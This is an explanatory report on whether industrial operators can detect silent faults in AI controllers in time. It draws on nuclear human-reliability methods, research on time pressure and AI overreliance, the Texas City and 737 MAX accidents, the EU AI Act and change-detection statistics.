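A fault may not develop at a steady rate. Williams and Yampolskiy describe a problem called bursting, which engineers encountered in the 1970s and 1980s with adaptive controllers, which adjust their own settings as they run. While the process was steady, the controller's input varied too little for it to estimate its settings correctly, so the settings drifted. The controller worked as expected for a long time, then suddenly began to oscillate, then became stable again. An analyst who assumed that such a fault grew slowly and steadily would badly overestimate the time an operator has to respond.

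### How nuclear analysts treat time

The nuclear industry has the longest tradition of estimating whether operators will act in time. THERP, a method Swain and Guttmann published in 1983, includes a curve that relates the probability of a failed diagnosis to the time since an alarm. Failure is practically certain in the first minute and becomes much less likely over the following hour. The curve is simple to use, but it does not separate operators who are slow from those who reach the wrong conclusion.

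In IDHEAS-ECA, the NRC separates the two. One probability, Pt, is the chance that the time required exceeds the time available when operators work at a normal pace. The other, Pc, is the chance that they make a mistake even though they have enough time, for example by misreading a display or choosing the wrong action. The overall probability of failure is:

P = 1 − (1 − Pc)(1 − Pt)

If the vessel's operators have a 10% chance of such a mistake, the overall probability of failure is about 30% when the level rises by 3 points a minute and about 11% when it rises by 1.5. At the slower rate, nearly all the risk comes from mistakes, so a company would gain little by giving operators more time. The NRC includes the effect of time pressure in Pc, because people who hurry make more mistakes. An analyst who also increased the estimate of the time required because of time pressure might count its effect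 twice.

The 2 minutes that the valve needs require the same care. The NRC adds the time the plant takes to reach the desired condition to the time required, whereas the vessel example subtracts it from the time available. Both methods give the same answer, but an analyst who used both would count the delay twice, and one who used neither would assume that the level drops as soon as the operator presses the button.

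The NRC recommends a lognormal distribution for the time required. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory had fitted four types of distribution to recorded completion times, and the lognormal fitted best. Most crews finish close to the median time, but a few take much longer. These slow crews can matter more than typical crews because they are the ones who miss the deadline.

Analysts often use a single figure instead, such as the average. *Estimating the Contributions to Human Error Probability*, a 2024 conference paper from the same laboratory, warns that this can hide the risk that comes from differences between crews and between plant conditions. On the vessel, the average response takes 6 minutes, which is 2 minutes less than the 8-minute deadline, yet more than one response in five comes too late.

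The time available is also uncertain, because the inflow may be higher or the valve further closed than the analyst assumed. The NRC suggests estimating a range for this time from computer simulations, expert judgement or basic engineering calculations, such as how long a tank takes to reach a certain level. It warns that using a single value makes Pt too low.

If both times are lognormal, the effect is easy to calculate:

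P(too late) = Φ[(ln m₁ − ln m₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²)]

Here, m₁ and m₂ are the medians of the time needed and the time available, s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of their logarithms, and Φ is the share of a normal distribution below a given value. If s₂ is 0.3 for the vessel, the share of late responses rises from 22% to 24% for the fast fault and from 1.6% to 2.8% for the slow one. The uncertainty raises the risk proportionally more for the slow fault, where the operator seemed to have plenty of time.

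These calculations are only as accurate as the response times used in them. The NRC has sorted its data on human error into 27 tables, but only two cover how much the time people need for a task varies. Hunter, Pan and colleagues, who work at the NRC, report that the agency has nevertheless begun applying the method, IDHEAS-ECA, and is considering it as a replacement for an older method when it assesses incidents and degraded equipment. For an AI system in a chemical plant, a company would have to collect its own response times.

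### Response times usually start at an alarm

The NRC measures the operators' response time from when they acknowledge a cue, such as an alarm, and subtracts any delay before that from the time available. This works well for a reactor fault that triggers an alarm at a known pressure or water level. If an AI fault gives no such cue, the analyst has to estimate when an operator would happen to notice it.

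Suppose the median response time of 5 minutes came from exercises that began with an alarm. Suppose also that a fault occurs without an alarm, and the operator is busy with a work permit and doesn't look at the level for 3 minutes. Only 5 of the 8 minutes remain, so half of the responses come too late. If the operator doesn't look for 6 minutes, 94% come too late. More time may pass before the deviation is visible in the readings.

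An ordinary high-level alarm set at 70% would sound almost 7 minutes after the fault began and leave about 80 seconds for a response. Only about 1% of operators in the example are that fast, so the alarm would be almost useless against this fault even if it worked correctly. Even if the level rose by only 1.5 points a minute, the alarm would leave less than 5 minutes, and more than half of the responses would come too late.

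A silent fault also makes it harder to correct a first mistake. Under the NRC's rules, analysts may assume that a crew recovers from an error only if the situation still allows it, cues reveal the error, someone is responsible for watching for those cues, and they come early enough. An operator who looks at the vessel after 4 minutes, sees 62% and attributes it to a brief surge in the inflow will get no alarm to prompt a second look. To recover, the operator has to check the level again, realise that the surge should have ended by then, and act before the eighth minute.

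Times from real control rooms are hard to find, but *Human Performance Analysis of Processes for Retrieving Beidou Satellite Navigation System* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) reports some from the ground control logs of China's satellite navigation system. The analysis covers 180 failures of one type of instrument, all of which began with an alarm. Operators at the navigation centre took 3.0 minutes on average to trace the problem to that instrument. A second centre then took 22.6 minutes to diagnose and restore the equipment, and the first centre took another 52.7 minutes to restart the navigation service.

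The times varied widely, with standard deviations of 2.6, 18.7 and 30.0 minutes. If the times were lognormal, the standard deviations of their logarithms were about 0.73, 0.72 and 0.53, so the 0.6 assumed for the vessel is realistic. The figure for the first step is the least certain, because that step was short and the logs recorded times only to the nearest minute.

Operators took longer to handle a failure when the fault was more complex or when it occurred within half an hour of a shift change. They were also slower between midnight and 4 a.m., so an analyst who measures response times during a daytime exercise will probably underestimate how long a night crew takes.

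These operators had two advantages that an operator facing an AI fault would lack. They had an alarm, and they had plenty of practice with this type of fault, since the 180 failures occurred over 16 months, or about one every three days. On the other hand, a satellite service has no equivalent of a vessel about to overflow, and people may work faster when they know that an accident is minutes away, although one way to save time is to accept what the AI suggests.

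### Time pressure and reliance on AI

The experiments partly support the idea that people check an AI's advice less when they are in a hurry, but the effect is smaller and less consistent than one might expect.

Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues asked people recruited online to choose medicines for imaginary aliens by applying logical rules (*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, 2023). Most had an AI that recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a correct but inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. In some periods, the screen showed a countdown and a recommended limit of 60 seconds for each alien. The researchers measured overreliance as the share of inferior or wrong recommendations that people followed.

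In the first experiment, each of the 159 participants worked both with and without the timers. Among those who saw the recommendation before making their own choice, overreliance was 51% without time pressure and 56% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. Under pressure they answered in 39 seconds on average instead of 48, but their accuracy hardly changed.

People who had worked with the timers in this design kept hurrying after the timers disappeared, so the second experiment gave each of 316 new participants either timers throughout or none at all. This time, overreliance rose significantly under pressure among those who saw the recommendation first. Under pressure, overreliance was also significantly higher in that group than among people who had to choose before seeing the recommendation.

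The carry-over in the first experiment may matter as much for a control room as the rise in the second. If hurrying becomes a habit, operators may keep checking the AI's advice quickly after a busy start to a shift, even when they have time to do it properly. The experiment lasted only 20 minutes, so it can't show how long such a habit would persist.

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment on AI advice in pathology, 28 participants gave the AI's advice more weight under time pressure. The increase was small but statistically significant, from 0.48 to 0.54 on a measure of that weight. Giving advice more weight is not always a mistake, because the advice may be right.

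Time pressure can improve results if the automation is reliable enough. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* describes an earlier study by Rice and Keller (2009), in which operators with plenty of time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid would have done alone. Under time pressure, they followed it more often and did at least as well as the aid.

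In two experiments, Rieger and Manzey (2020), from the Berlin group behind the AutoCAMS studies, found no such benefit. Participants searched X-ray images of luggage for 4.5 or 9 seconds, unaided or with an automated aid of high or low reliability. Time pressure made unaided people perform worse. It also made aided people perform worse when the advice came before their search, but not when it came after. People and automation together mostly did worse than the automation alone, even with 9 seconds to search.

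People under time pressure may also use automation more without changing how they approach the task. Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues had participants plan missile strikes and tightened the time limits towards the end of the mission. Participants then used the automation significantly more often, but their problem-solving strategies did not change significantly. Swaroop and colleagues cite work by Cao and colleagues in which time pressure increased or decreased reliance on AI, depending on the type of task and when in the decision the pressure began.

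Some researchers treat the question as more settled. *Offloading Score* (2026) cites "robust evidence" that time pressure makes people rely more on external tools, including work by Swaroop and colleagues. It then tests a new measure of reliance by checking whether people score higher with one hour for a programming task than with four. If pressure does not reliably increase reliance, a low score in the one-hour group could mean either that the measure is poor or that the participants did not rely more on AI.

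None of this research involved operators of an industrial process, and the experimenters created the pressure by setting time limits. With a silent fault, by contrast, no one feels any pressure until the operator notices the rising level, however little time remains. An operator who notices it at 70% has little time left and may be tempted to accept the next suggestion from the AI that caused the problem.

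Where AI only advises, time pressure is more likely to come from ordinary workload, such as a queue of recommendations to review. A company could ask operators to make their own assessment before they see the AI's recommendation. Swaroop and colleagues' first experiment gives an idea of how much time this adds. Under time pressure, people took 56 seconds when they answered first and 39 seconds when they saw the recommendation first. An extra 17 seconds would hardly matter on the vessel, but it could use up much of the time available when a crane is swinging a load.

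### Assumed and actual response times on the Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes show what can happen when designers assume crews will respond faster than they do. A Lion Air aircraft crashed in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines aircraft in March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, a sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, and flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down in response. MCAS followed fixed rules and did not use AI, but it sent valid commands based on bad data, and Boeing relied on the pilots to stop it.

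Boeing assumed in its safety assessment that pilots would recognise the unwanted movement and counter it within a few seconds. On the Ethiopian flight, the pilots took roughly half a minute from the first MCAS command to switch off the motor that was moving the tail. By then the aircraft was too far out of balance and flying too fast for them to bring the tail back by hand. They later switched the motor on again, and MCAS pushed the nose down once more. The Lion Air pilots countered the software's commands for several minutes but never switched off the motor.

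But a different crew had faced the same fault on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight. With help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, they switched off the motor and landed safely. A single assumed response time does not account for such differences between crews.

The faulty sensor set off several warnings at once, including a shaking control column and conflicting speed readings, but none indicated that MCAS was moving the tail. The crews had to work through these warnings as well, which left them less time to diagnose the problem. Boeing had used a simulator to test how pilots responded to unwanted tail movement, but without the other warnings that a failed sensor would cause. A plant that times its operators in an exercise can make the same mistake if it tells them beforehand that the AI is about to fail, or shows them the rising level without the other work and alarms of a normal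 shift.

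## Does understanding the process help more than understanding the AI?

Understanding the process probably helps operators notice that something has already gone wrong more than understanding the AI does, because the signs appear in the process whatever the cause. The evidence is indirect, though, and in one experiment people who had learned the theory of a process were no better at diagnosing unfamiliar faults than people who had not. Knowing where an AI system is unreliable can help earlier, before its output affects the plant.

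### The same signs whatever the cause

Markussen and colleagues make their claim about an operator who gets no alarm and must rely on measurements alone. A badly trained model, a software error or a cyber attack could each close the vessel's outlet valve too far, and the level would rise in the same way. An operator who knows how the level should behave can notice the rise without knowing the cause.

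Understanding the AI helps with fewer causes of unsafe conditions than understanding the process does. An operator who knows that the training data contained no foam has a reason to watch the controller closely when the liquid foams. That knowledge does not help with a cyber attack or a hidden software error.

So process insight applies more widely, but this alone doesn't show that operators who have it notice more faults. They also have to look at the right readings and realise in time what they mean. The fault also has to show in the readings, and it may not. If an AI system postpones replacing a worn part, for example, the process may run normally until the part breaks.

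### What an operator has to know about the process

Much of process insight rests on the mass balance. Material that enters a vessel either leaves it or stays in it, so any difference between inflow and outflow has to appear as a change in the amount inside. If the density of the liquid stays the same, volumes can stand in for masses. Suppose that each percentage point of level on the vessel corresponds to 100 litres. With flows in litres per minute:

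change in level (in points) = (inflow − outflow) × minutes / 100

In normal operation, 500 litres flow in and 500 flow out every minute. If the AI controller closes the valve until only 400 flow out, the level rises from 50% to 60% in 10 minutes. If the screen still shows 50% by then, the level and flow readings can't all be right unless liquid is escaping somewhere. The operator doesn't yet know whether the cause is the level sensor, a flow meter or a leak, but knows that the 50% reading needs checking.

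This kind of check can also reveal a fault that automatic controllers hide. *Process* (Jelsma and Bijlstra, 1990) describes a simulated distillation system built for research on operator training. The system separates a mixture of water and alcohol into two products, and six controllers regulate its flows, levels and temperature. When the system leaks, the two products add up to less than the feed. But the controllers adjust their valves to keep each value within its limits, so an operator who watches only for values outside those limits may notice the leak late.

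An energy balance does the same for heat. If more heat enters a reactor than leaves it, the temperature rises. Goodstein, Pedersen and colleagues point out in *The Operator's Diagnosis Task under Abnormal Operating Conditions in Industrial Process Plant* (1974) that an operator can control a rising temperature by reducing the heat input, whether the cause is poor cooling, a lower load or a change in heat transfer.

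Balances don't tell operators how quickly the process will respond. If the vessel's level is rising by 3 points a minute when the operator opens the valve, it rises by another 6 points before the correction takes effect 2 minutes later. An operator who doesn't expect this delay may think the correction has failed and open the valve much further, which makes the level fall too far.

Operators also need to know which limits matter. A level of 70% leaves a margin of 10 points on the vessel, but would already be dangerous in a tank that overflows at 65%. And they need to know how automatic control changes what they see. Goodstein and colleagues warn that control loops can make it hard to identify a situation just by observing the plant. When a loop controls the vessel's level, the valve position can be more informative than the level itself.

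### A false level reading at Texas City

In March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people. Operators were restarting a 52-metre-tall distillation tower that separated flammable hydrocarbons. AI played no part, but the accident shows how a balance check can expose a false reading, and why experienced operators may not make one. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) reconstructed the morning in its *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007).

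The tower's level transmitter covered only a 1.5-metre range near the bottom. Overnight, operators had filled the tower to about 4 metres, above that range. The day shift resumed pumping at 9:51 a.m. with the outlet valve at the bottom closed.

| Time | Transmitter reading | Actual height of the liquid |
|---|---|---|
| 11:16 a.m. | 93% | 20 m |
| 11:50 a.m. | 88% | 30 m |
| 12:42 p.m. | 80% | 43 m |
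| 1:04 p.m. | 78% | 48 m |

At 10:10 a.m., the instruments showed 20,000 barrels a day entering the tower and 4,100 leaving through the bottom valve. The outflow reading was also wrong, and probably nothing was leaving. Even if both readings had been correct, about 660 barrels an hour would have been accumulating in the tower.

According to the heights in the table, the liquid rose by roughly 11 or 12 metres an hour during the first part of the morning. If a fifth of the feed had been leaving, as the instruments indicated, the liquid would still have risen by about 9 metres an hour. At that rate, the transmitter's reading should have gone from the bottom of its span to the top in 10 minutes. Instead, it slowly fell for three hours. The flow and level readings were inconsistent from shortly after 10 a.m., about three hours before the explosion.

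The operator at the control board had six years of experience in that job, including four startups in the previous five years. He knew the bottom valve was closed, but he believed the falling level reading because, in his experience, the level normally dropped as the tower heated up. When the pressure rose at 12:41 p.m., the crew attributed it to overheating at the bottom of the tower, which had also happened in earlier startups. In both cases, they relied on experience to find a harmless explanation for a reading that should have worried them.

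The CSB found that BP's training for this unit had not covered the importance of material balance calculations or how to avoid high liquid levels in towers. BP's own *Fatal Accident Investigation Report* similarly concluded that the operator did not understand that a very high level and a high temperature at the base would contribute to high pressure.

A mass balance alone would not have been enough at the end, because the crew also needed to track the heat. Liquid finally began to leave the tower at 12:59 p.m., and by 1:04 p.m. the outflow was 27,500 barrels a day, well above the inflow, so the total amount in the tower was falling. However, the hot liquid leaving the tower passed through a heat exchanger and warmed the incoming feed. The tower's contents expanded and approached boiling, and the level at the top kept rising until liquid spilled into the vapour pipe at about 1:14 p.m. An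 operator who looked only at the flows would have thought the danger was passing.

We can't conclude from the accident that better process insight would have prevented the explosion. The operator had worked 12-hour shifts for 29 consecutive days and slept five to six hours a night, and CSB concludes that fatigue likely contributed. He was also in charge of three units, which BP estimated took about 10.5 hours of a 12-hour shift to run even without a startup. An operator that tired and busy may not think of doing a mass balance, even if he knows how.

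The alarms didn't prompt him either. One high-level alarm sounded at 3:09 a.m. and stayed on for the rest of the incident. Operators routinely filled the tower above that alarm's limit during startups, so the alarm didn't distinguish this startup from earlier ones. A second alarm, set slightly higher, failed to sound.

An AI controller that relied on the same transmitter could have kept the valve closed for the same reason the operator did. The screen would have shown the same contradiction between flows and level, and an explanation of the controller's algorithm would not have revealed it. In this respect, Texas City supports Markussen and colleagues. But simple subtraction could have exposed the false reading, so their phrase "deep insight" doesn't quite describe what was missing. The operator needed the habit of comparing the readings and a reason to distrust one of them.

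### Learning the theory and using it

Even if process insight is valuable, an experiment in *The effects of type of knowledge upon human problem solving* (Morris and Rouse, 1985) suggests that teaching operators more about how the process works may achieve little by itself.

Participants operated PLANT, a simulation in which liquid flows through a series of tanks connected by valves. They had to keep production going and diagnose familiar and unfamiliar failures. All of them received minimal instructions. One group received nothing else, a second also received procedures for running the system, a third also learned the principles that govern how its parts affect one another, and a fourth received both.

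A written test at the end confirmed that the groups differed in what they knew. Yet the instructions did not affect how much participants produced or how well they diagnosed unfamiliar failures, but the groups with procedures controlled the system more steadily.

This result counts against equating process insight with theory, because principles ought to help most with unfamiliar failures, which no procedure covers. In her dissertation on the experiment, *Human Problem Solving in Process Control*, Morris (1983) recommends that companies be selective about including theory in training, give operators practice on the real or a simulated process, and help them use the knowledge they already have.

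Jelsma and Bijlstra draw a similar conclusion from research on PLANT and two other simple simulations. They argue that traditional operator training gives theory more weight than its practical value justifies, and that training should instead develop procedures for managing faults. But they caution that results from these simulations may be less valid for real plants, so they built the more realistic distillation system.

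The experiment doesn't refute Markussen and colleagues. Written instruction in principles is very different from the insight an operator acquires over years in one plant. Participants in every group could also learn how the tanks behaved by running the simulation, which may have reduced the advantage of knowing the principles in advance. And the experiment measured whether people found the cause of an unfamiliar failure, whereas an operator who has to prevent an accident may only need to notice that something is wrong and stop the inflow.

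Still, the finding that people knew more but did no better fits Texas City, where the operator knew the valve was closed but did not conclude that the tower was filling. This suggests that companies should worry less about whether operators can explain a mass balance than about whether they use one during a shift.

A procedure can help with that, even when nobody has foreseen the AI fault, because it doesn't have to name the fault. An instruction to compare the flows into and out of the vessel with the change in level every 15 minutes works for a false level reading, a leak or an AI controller that has closed the valve too far. The procedure ensures that someone makes the comparison the principle calls for. Operators may still carry out the check without taking in the numbers, as some of the AutoCAMS participants did when they checked wrong diagnoses.

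### Noticing trouble before an alarm does

Goodstein and colleagues, at the Danish research centre Risø, wrote in 1974 that there were signs that operators can often detect an abnormal situation before any value reaches an alarm limit. If so, real operators may be better at catching silent faults than the students in AutoCAMS. Goodstein and colleagues knew control rooms well, but they give no figures or examples to support the claim.

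They give two reasons why early detection matters, and both apply to AI. It gives the operator more time, and it can catch situations that the alarm system's designer did not foresee. Suppose the vessel's level is rising by 3 points a minute and the operator notices the rise at 56%. That leaves 6 minutes to start a correction. With the response times assumed for the vessel, about 38% of responses would still come too late, compared with nearly all responses to an alarm at 70%.

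*ACT-R based human digital twin to enhance operators' performance in process industries* (Balaji, Shahab and colleagues, 2023) refers to the team's earlier studies of control room operators, in which experts and novices had different mental models (internal pictures of how the process works). The team has also developed a way to measure how actively an operator monitors the process from their eye movements. This could show whether operators who understand the process better look at the right readings before an alarm sounds.

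Their own 2023 experiment doesn't answer that. Ten participants dealt with disturbances in a simulated chemical plant, with 2 minutes to bring the process under control before it shut down automatically. A beep and a change of colour announced each abnormality, so the experiment shows where people look once they know there is a problem.

Experience can also delay detection. Goodstein and colleagues expect operators to consider the most probable explanations first, and warn of the tendency to "see only what one wishes to see" once a few typical signs fit an explanation. The most probable explanations will be ones the operator has met before. At Texas City, the falling level and the high pressure both had familiar explanations. An operator who has seen hundreds of brief surges in the vessel's inflow will probably suspect another one, even when the cause is a new AI controller that has closed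 the valve.

Unlike memory of past events, a balance doesn't depend on whether the fault has happened before, and it remains valid if the AI runs the plant in a way that no operator would have chosen.

### When knowledge of the AI helps

Understanding the AI helps most before its output has affected the process. If operators know that the controller has never encountered foam, they can take over the valve as soon as foam appears, while the level is still at 50%. Operators who understood only the process would notice the problem only after the level had begun to move. They still need to understand the process well enough to recognise foam and know that it matters.

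Judging maintenance advice depends even more on understanding the AI. Suppose a model recommends inspecting a pump every 12 months instead of every 6. Even if the pump's readings are normal today, they may not show whether the longer interval is safe. An operator can judge this better by checking whether the model's data included failures of this type of pump, under similar conditions and over intervals that long.

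AI can also change what normal looks like. The vessel's level has so far had a fixed target of 50%, but an AI controller might let it vary between 40% and 65% to keep the flow downstream steady. If the level rises to 62%, an operator who expects 50% may mistake normal operation for a deviation. With process insight, the operator can tell that more liquid is arriving than leaving, but has to know the controller's current target to judge whether the rise is intended.

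In all of these examples, the operator needs to know where the system is reliable, what information it uses and what its objective is, but not how a neural network turns inputs into a valve position. Markussen and colleagues compare process insight with insight into "how the AI algorithm works", and the comparison is easier to accept if it refers only to the algorithm. They may well be right that operators gain little from learning the mathematics, but knowing the system's limits could still help.

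But those limits may be hard to learn. Markussen and colleagues cite research showing that as a system becomes more capable and complex, users become less able to understand it and monitor it reliably. AI systems may also change after operators have been trained, because they are updated or continue to learn. If a retrained controller now handles foam well but has become worse at handling a sudden increase in inflow, an operator relying on last year's warning will watch for the wrong situation.

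Markussen and colleagues point out that language models can present a plan in realistic language, which may make people more inclined to agree with it than to examine it. They also worry that people who use AI for low-risk office work will get used to its shortcomings and bring that attitude to work where mistakes are dangerous. A general understanding of AI could help here, because an operator who knows that a language model can write a convincing explanation for a wrong plan has a reason to check the plan itself.

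### Explanations and real-time information

Designers can help operators understand an AI system by explaining why it produced an output (explainability) and by showing in real time what it perceives, is doing and plans to do (transparency). Markussen and colleagues expect explainability to help people build an accurate picture of how the system works, and transparency to help them follow what is happening at the moment.

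On the vessel, a transparent controller might show that it measures an inflow of 400 litres a minute, will reduce the outflow to match, and predicts that the level will stay at 50%. If the flow meter beside the pipe shows 500 litres a minute, the operator can see the mistake before the level changes. Even without the flow meter, a level reading of 53% three minutes later would show the operator that either the controller's model of the process or the reading itself is wrong. In both cases, information about the AI helps because the operator can compare it with the process.

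The best evidence on transparency comes from *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a review by van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022). Van de Merwe works at DNV and co-wrote DNV's report for Havtil. The review searched three databases for experiments published from 2000 to early 2021 that compared degrees of transparency in safety-critical work. Of more than 1,500 papers, 17 met the criteria.

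Overall, transparency tended to improve people's awareness of the situation and their performance without adding to their mental workload. But the results varied with the task, the type of automation and how well designers had built the extra information into the main display. Two earlier reviews, each of five experiments, had also found inconsistent results, and in one, more transparency did not consistently improve performance.

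The 17 experiments provide only limited evidence about industrial processes. Nine of the experiments came from the military, mostly on drones and support for ground troops. Only one came from the nuclear industry, which has the most similar control rooms, and none came from oil, gas or chemical production.

Van de Merwe and colleagues also limit their conclusion to people who respond to an automated system's proposals or supervise it. They don't extend it to people who only monitor, although the review included experiments on such people. This limit matters for the silent fault because the conclusion applies more clearly to an operator who reviews an AI adviser's valve settings than to one who watches an AI controller for hours with nothing to approve.

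A display that leads people to trust a mostly reliable AI can raise their average performance even if they catch fewer of the AI's mistakes. To find out whether transparency makes operators a better safeguard, researchers have to report separately what people do when the AI is wrong.

### How to compare the two kinds of knowledge

Morris and Rouse compared different kinds of knowledge about a process, while the transparency experiments compared different amounts of information about automation. An experiment would have to vary both to test the claim by Markussen and colleagues.

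An experiment could compare the two kinds of understanding by having operators supervise a simulated plant in which an AI controller sometimes errs without an alarm. One group would practise working with the plant's balances, delays and limits, and another would study the controller's data, limits and past errors. A third would do both in the same total time, and a control group would get only basic instructions. The main measure would be the share of faults each group noticed in time to act. The experimenters should also count false alarms, because operators who distrust everything would flag every fault without being able to tell faults from normal operation.

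The faults in the test would need different causes. If understanding the process helps because it works whatever the cause of a fault, the group that practised it should do about equally well with foam, a drifting sensor and a software error. The group that studied the controller should do well with foam, which it has studied, and badly with the software error. A test that used only known weaknesses of the AI would favour the group that studied the controller. So would a test that used only bad maintenance advice, because its effects would not appear in the process in time.

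### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which applies to high-risk AI systems, concentrates on understanding the AI. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires suppliers to provide these systems in a way that lets overseers "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations". Overseers must also be able to monitor the system for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, override it, and stop it in a safe state.

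Article 14 need not conflict with Markussen and colleagues' view that process insight is far more valuable. It asks operators to understand the AI system's capacities and limitations, which is practical knowledge for judging when to be suspicious, and doesn't require them to understand the algorithm. Its focus on the AI system also makes sense because the supplier may know little about the plant where a customer installs it. But if a company relied on Article 14 alone, its operators could understand the controller's limits without ever having practised a mass balance.

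The article also requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias. Warnings had a weak effect in the AutoCAMS experiments, which suggests that awareness alone is unlikely to be enough.

According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment postponed high-risk requirements such as these until 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists and until 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products.

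Many industrial AI systems may not fall under these rules. The listed uses include safety components in the supply of gas, which DNV understands to cover systems whose failure could interrupt gas deliveries. Markussen and colleagues expect it to be unclear whether the rules cover advisory, planning and condition-monitoring systems, because the Act exempts some systems that only prepare or improve human work. A model that reduces steam use in a chemical plant might not count as high-risk, even if its mistakes could push the process towards an unsafe state.

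### How automation can erode process insight

The case for process insight depends on operators having it, but automation gives them fewer opportunities to acquire it. Jelsma and Bijlstra described this problem in 1990. Operators of automated plants mostly monitor, and intervene only when production is poor or something fails. They get little practice with normal operation, which the controllers handle, or with faults, which are rare.

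On-the-job training doesn't make up for this if it covers only what happens to occur. At Texas City, it dealt mainly with routine duties, and trainees went through the startup procedure only if the unit started up during their training. BP's computer-based lessons taught facts such as which alarm belonged to which piece of equipment, but according to the CSB, they did not teach operators about the process or its safe limits.

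AI can take over some of the work that conventional automation leaves to people. In a conventional plant, a controller holds the level at 50%, but a person may still choose the target and decide how much steam to use. Each choice involves a prediction, and the plant's response shows whether it was right. If an AI system makes these choices every few minutes, the operator sees the results without having predicted anything. Markussen and colleagues warn that people who routinely accept a system's proposals can become "button pushers" who can no longer monitor it adequately.

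How quickly operators lose skills, and which they lose first, is less clear. The AutoCAMS participants who became slightly worse at manual control had used the aid for only a few hours, after learning to run the system without it. New operators in a plant that AI already runs may never learn to run it without AI.

Simulators can provide some of the missing practice, but research on how best to use them has been limited. According to Jelsma and Bijlstra, Morris and colleagues gave these reasons: realistic simulators are expensive, people need long training before they can take part in an experiment, and often only the operators of one particular plant are suitable. A company that introduces AI may also not notice the effects of the missing practice for years, because the first people to supervise the system will have learned the process before AI ran it.

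## Why are small deviations hard to notice?

Even an operator who knows the process well and looks at the right reading may be unable to tell a small deviation from ordinary variation. Readings vary even when nothing is wrong, so a small shift becomes clear only after many readings. Automatic controllers make detection harder because they correct the value the operator watches, leaving the signs of the fault elsewhere. Markussen and colleagues claim that people can miss small deviations however much they know, and the mathematics largely supports this claim, at least for a person who relies on a single measurement.

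### Hits, misses and false alarms

Suppose the vessel's AI controller starts to hold the level at 51% instead of 50%. In normal operation, noise pushes about one reading in six above 51%, so a reading of 51.4% is weak evidence of a change. The operator has to decide how high a reading must be to count as a sign of trouble.

Signal detection theory analyses an operator's choice of whether to report a deviation. In *Psychophysical Models for Signal Detection with Time Varying Uncertainty*, Gai (1975) traces the theory's terms to the design of radar receivers during the Second World War, and psychologists later applied them to human observers. Reporting a real deviation is a hit, overlooking one is a miss, and reporting a deviation when the process is normal is a false alarm.

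On the vessel, the chance of each outcome follows from the normal distribution:

| Threshold | False alarms when the level is 50% | Hits when the level is 51% | Hits when the level is 53% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 16% of readings | 50% | 98% |
| 52% | 2.3% | 16% | 84% |
| 53% | 0.1% | 2.3% | 50% |

With one reading a minute, a threshold of 51% would give about 114 false alarms in a 12-hour shift, and an operator who investigated them all would have little time for anything else. A threshold of 53% would give about one false alarm, but only one reading in 44 would cross it during the 1-point deviation.

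Sensitivity measures how well an observer can tell a fault from normal operation. For a single reading, it is the shift divided by the standard deviation of the noise. If the standard deviation is 1 point, sensitivity is 1 for a 1-point shift and 3 for a 3-point shift. Moving the threshold doesn't change sensitivity, so an operator who raises the alarm only for large deviations can have the same sensitivity as one who also raises it for small ones, but will miss more faults and raise fewer false alarms. To detect more faults without more false alarms, the operator needs a less noisy sensor, another source of information or more readings.

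### Why half the shift takes four times as long

The average of several readings is less noisy than one reading. If the errors are independent, the average of n readings has a standard deviation of σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of a single reading. Suppose the operator wants a shift of d points to stand three standard deviations clear of normal. The number of readings required is:

n = 9σ² / d²

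If the standard deviation of the readings (σ) is 1 point, detecting a shift of 3 points takes one reading, a shift of 1 point takes 9, and a shift of half a point takes 36. Halving the shift quadruples the number of readings needed, because that number is inversely proportional to the square of the shift.

The best possible method follows nearly the same rule. To compare methods fairly, mathematicians fix how often each may raise a false alarm and then measure how long it takes to signal a real change. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Gary Lorden's work, describes how he put this in terms of the worst case, meaning the longest average delay over all the moments when the change might occur and everything the readings might have shown before it. As false alarms become rare, the shortest achievable delay, in readings, approaches:

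delay ≈ ln(γ) / D

γ is the average number of readings between false alarms. D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures the average evidence of the change in one reading. For a shift of d points in normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, D is d²/(2σ²), which gives the inverse square. No method that meets the same limit on false alarms can do better in the long run, according to *Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection* (2022).

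If the company accepts one false alarm a month, γ is 43,200 readings and its logarithm is 10.7. The formula then gives a delay of about 21 minutes for a 1-point shift and 85 minutes for half a point.

Training and experience cannot overcome this limit, because it depends only on the information in the readings. But the limit applies to one set of readings, and adding another level gauge with independent noise would double the evidence and halve the delay.

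The calculation also assumes that the errors in successive readings are independent. In a real plant, liquid sloshes and valves keep adjusting, so a high reading often follows another high one. Ten such readings may provide no more evidence than three or four independent ones, in which case the true delay is longer than calculated.

### Control charts and cumulative sums

A control chart plots each reading against an upper and a lower limit and signals when one falls outside them. Engineers often set the limits three standard deviations from normal, which is 47% and 53% for the vessel. Even when the process is normal, about one reading in 370 falls outside the limits, which causes a false alarm about once every six hours.

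Each reading on this chart is compared with the limit independently of earlier readings. If the level settles at 51%, each reading has a 2.3% chance of crossing the limit, so the first crossing takes about 44 readings on average (1/0.023).

A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart adds up small differences instead. On the vessel, it could subtract 50.5 from each reading and add the result to a running total, resetting the total to zero whenever it would become negative. When the level is 50%, each reading lowers the total by half a point on average, so it keeps returning to zero. If the level rises to 51%, each reading raises the total by half a point on average, and the chart signals when the total passes 4.8 points. A second total detects falls in the same way. With these settings, the chart gives false alarms about as often as the ordinary chart.

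| Shift in level | Three-standard-deviation chart | Cumulative-sum chart |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 2 readings | 2 to 3 readings |
| 1 point | 44 readings | 10 readings |
| Half a point | 155 readings | 35 readings |

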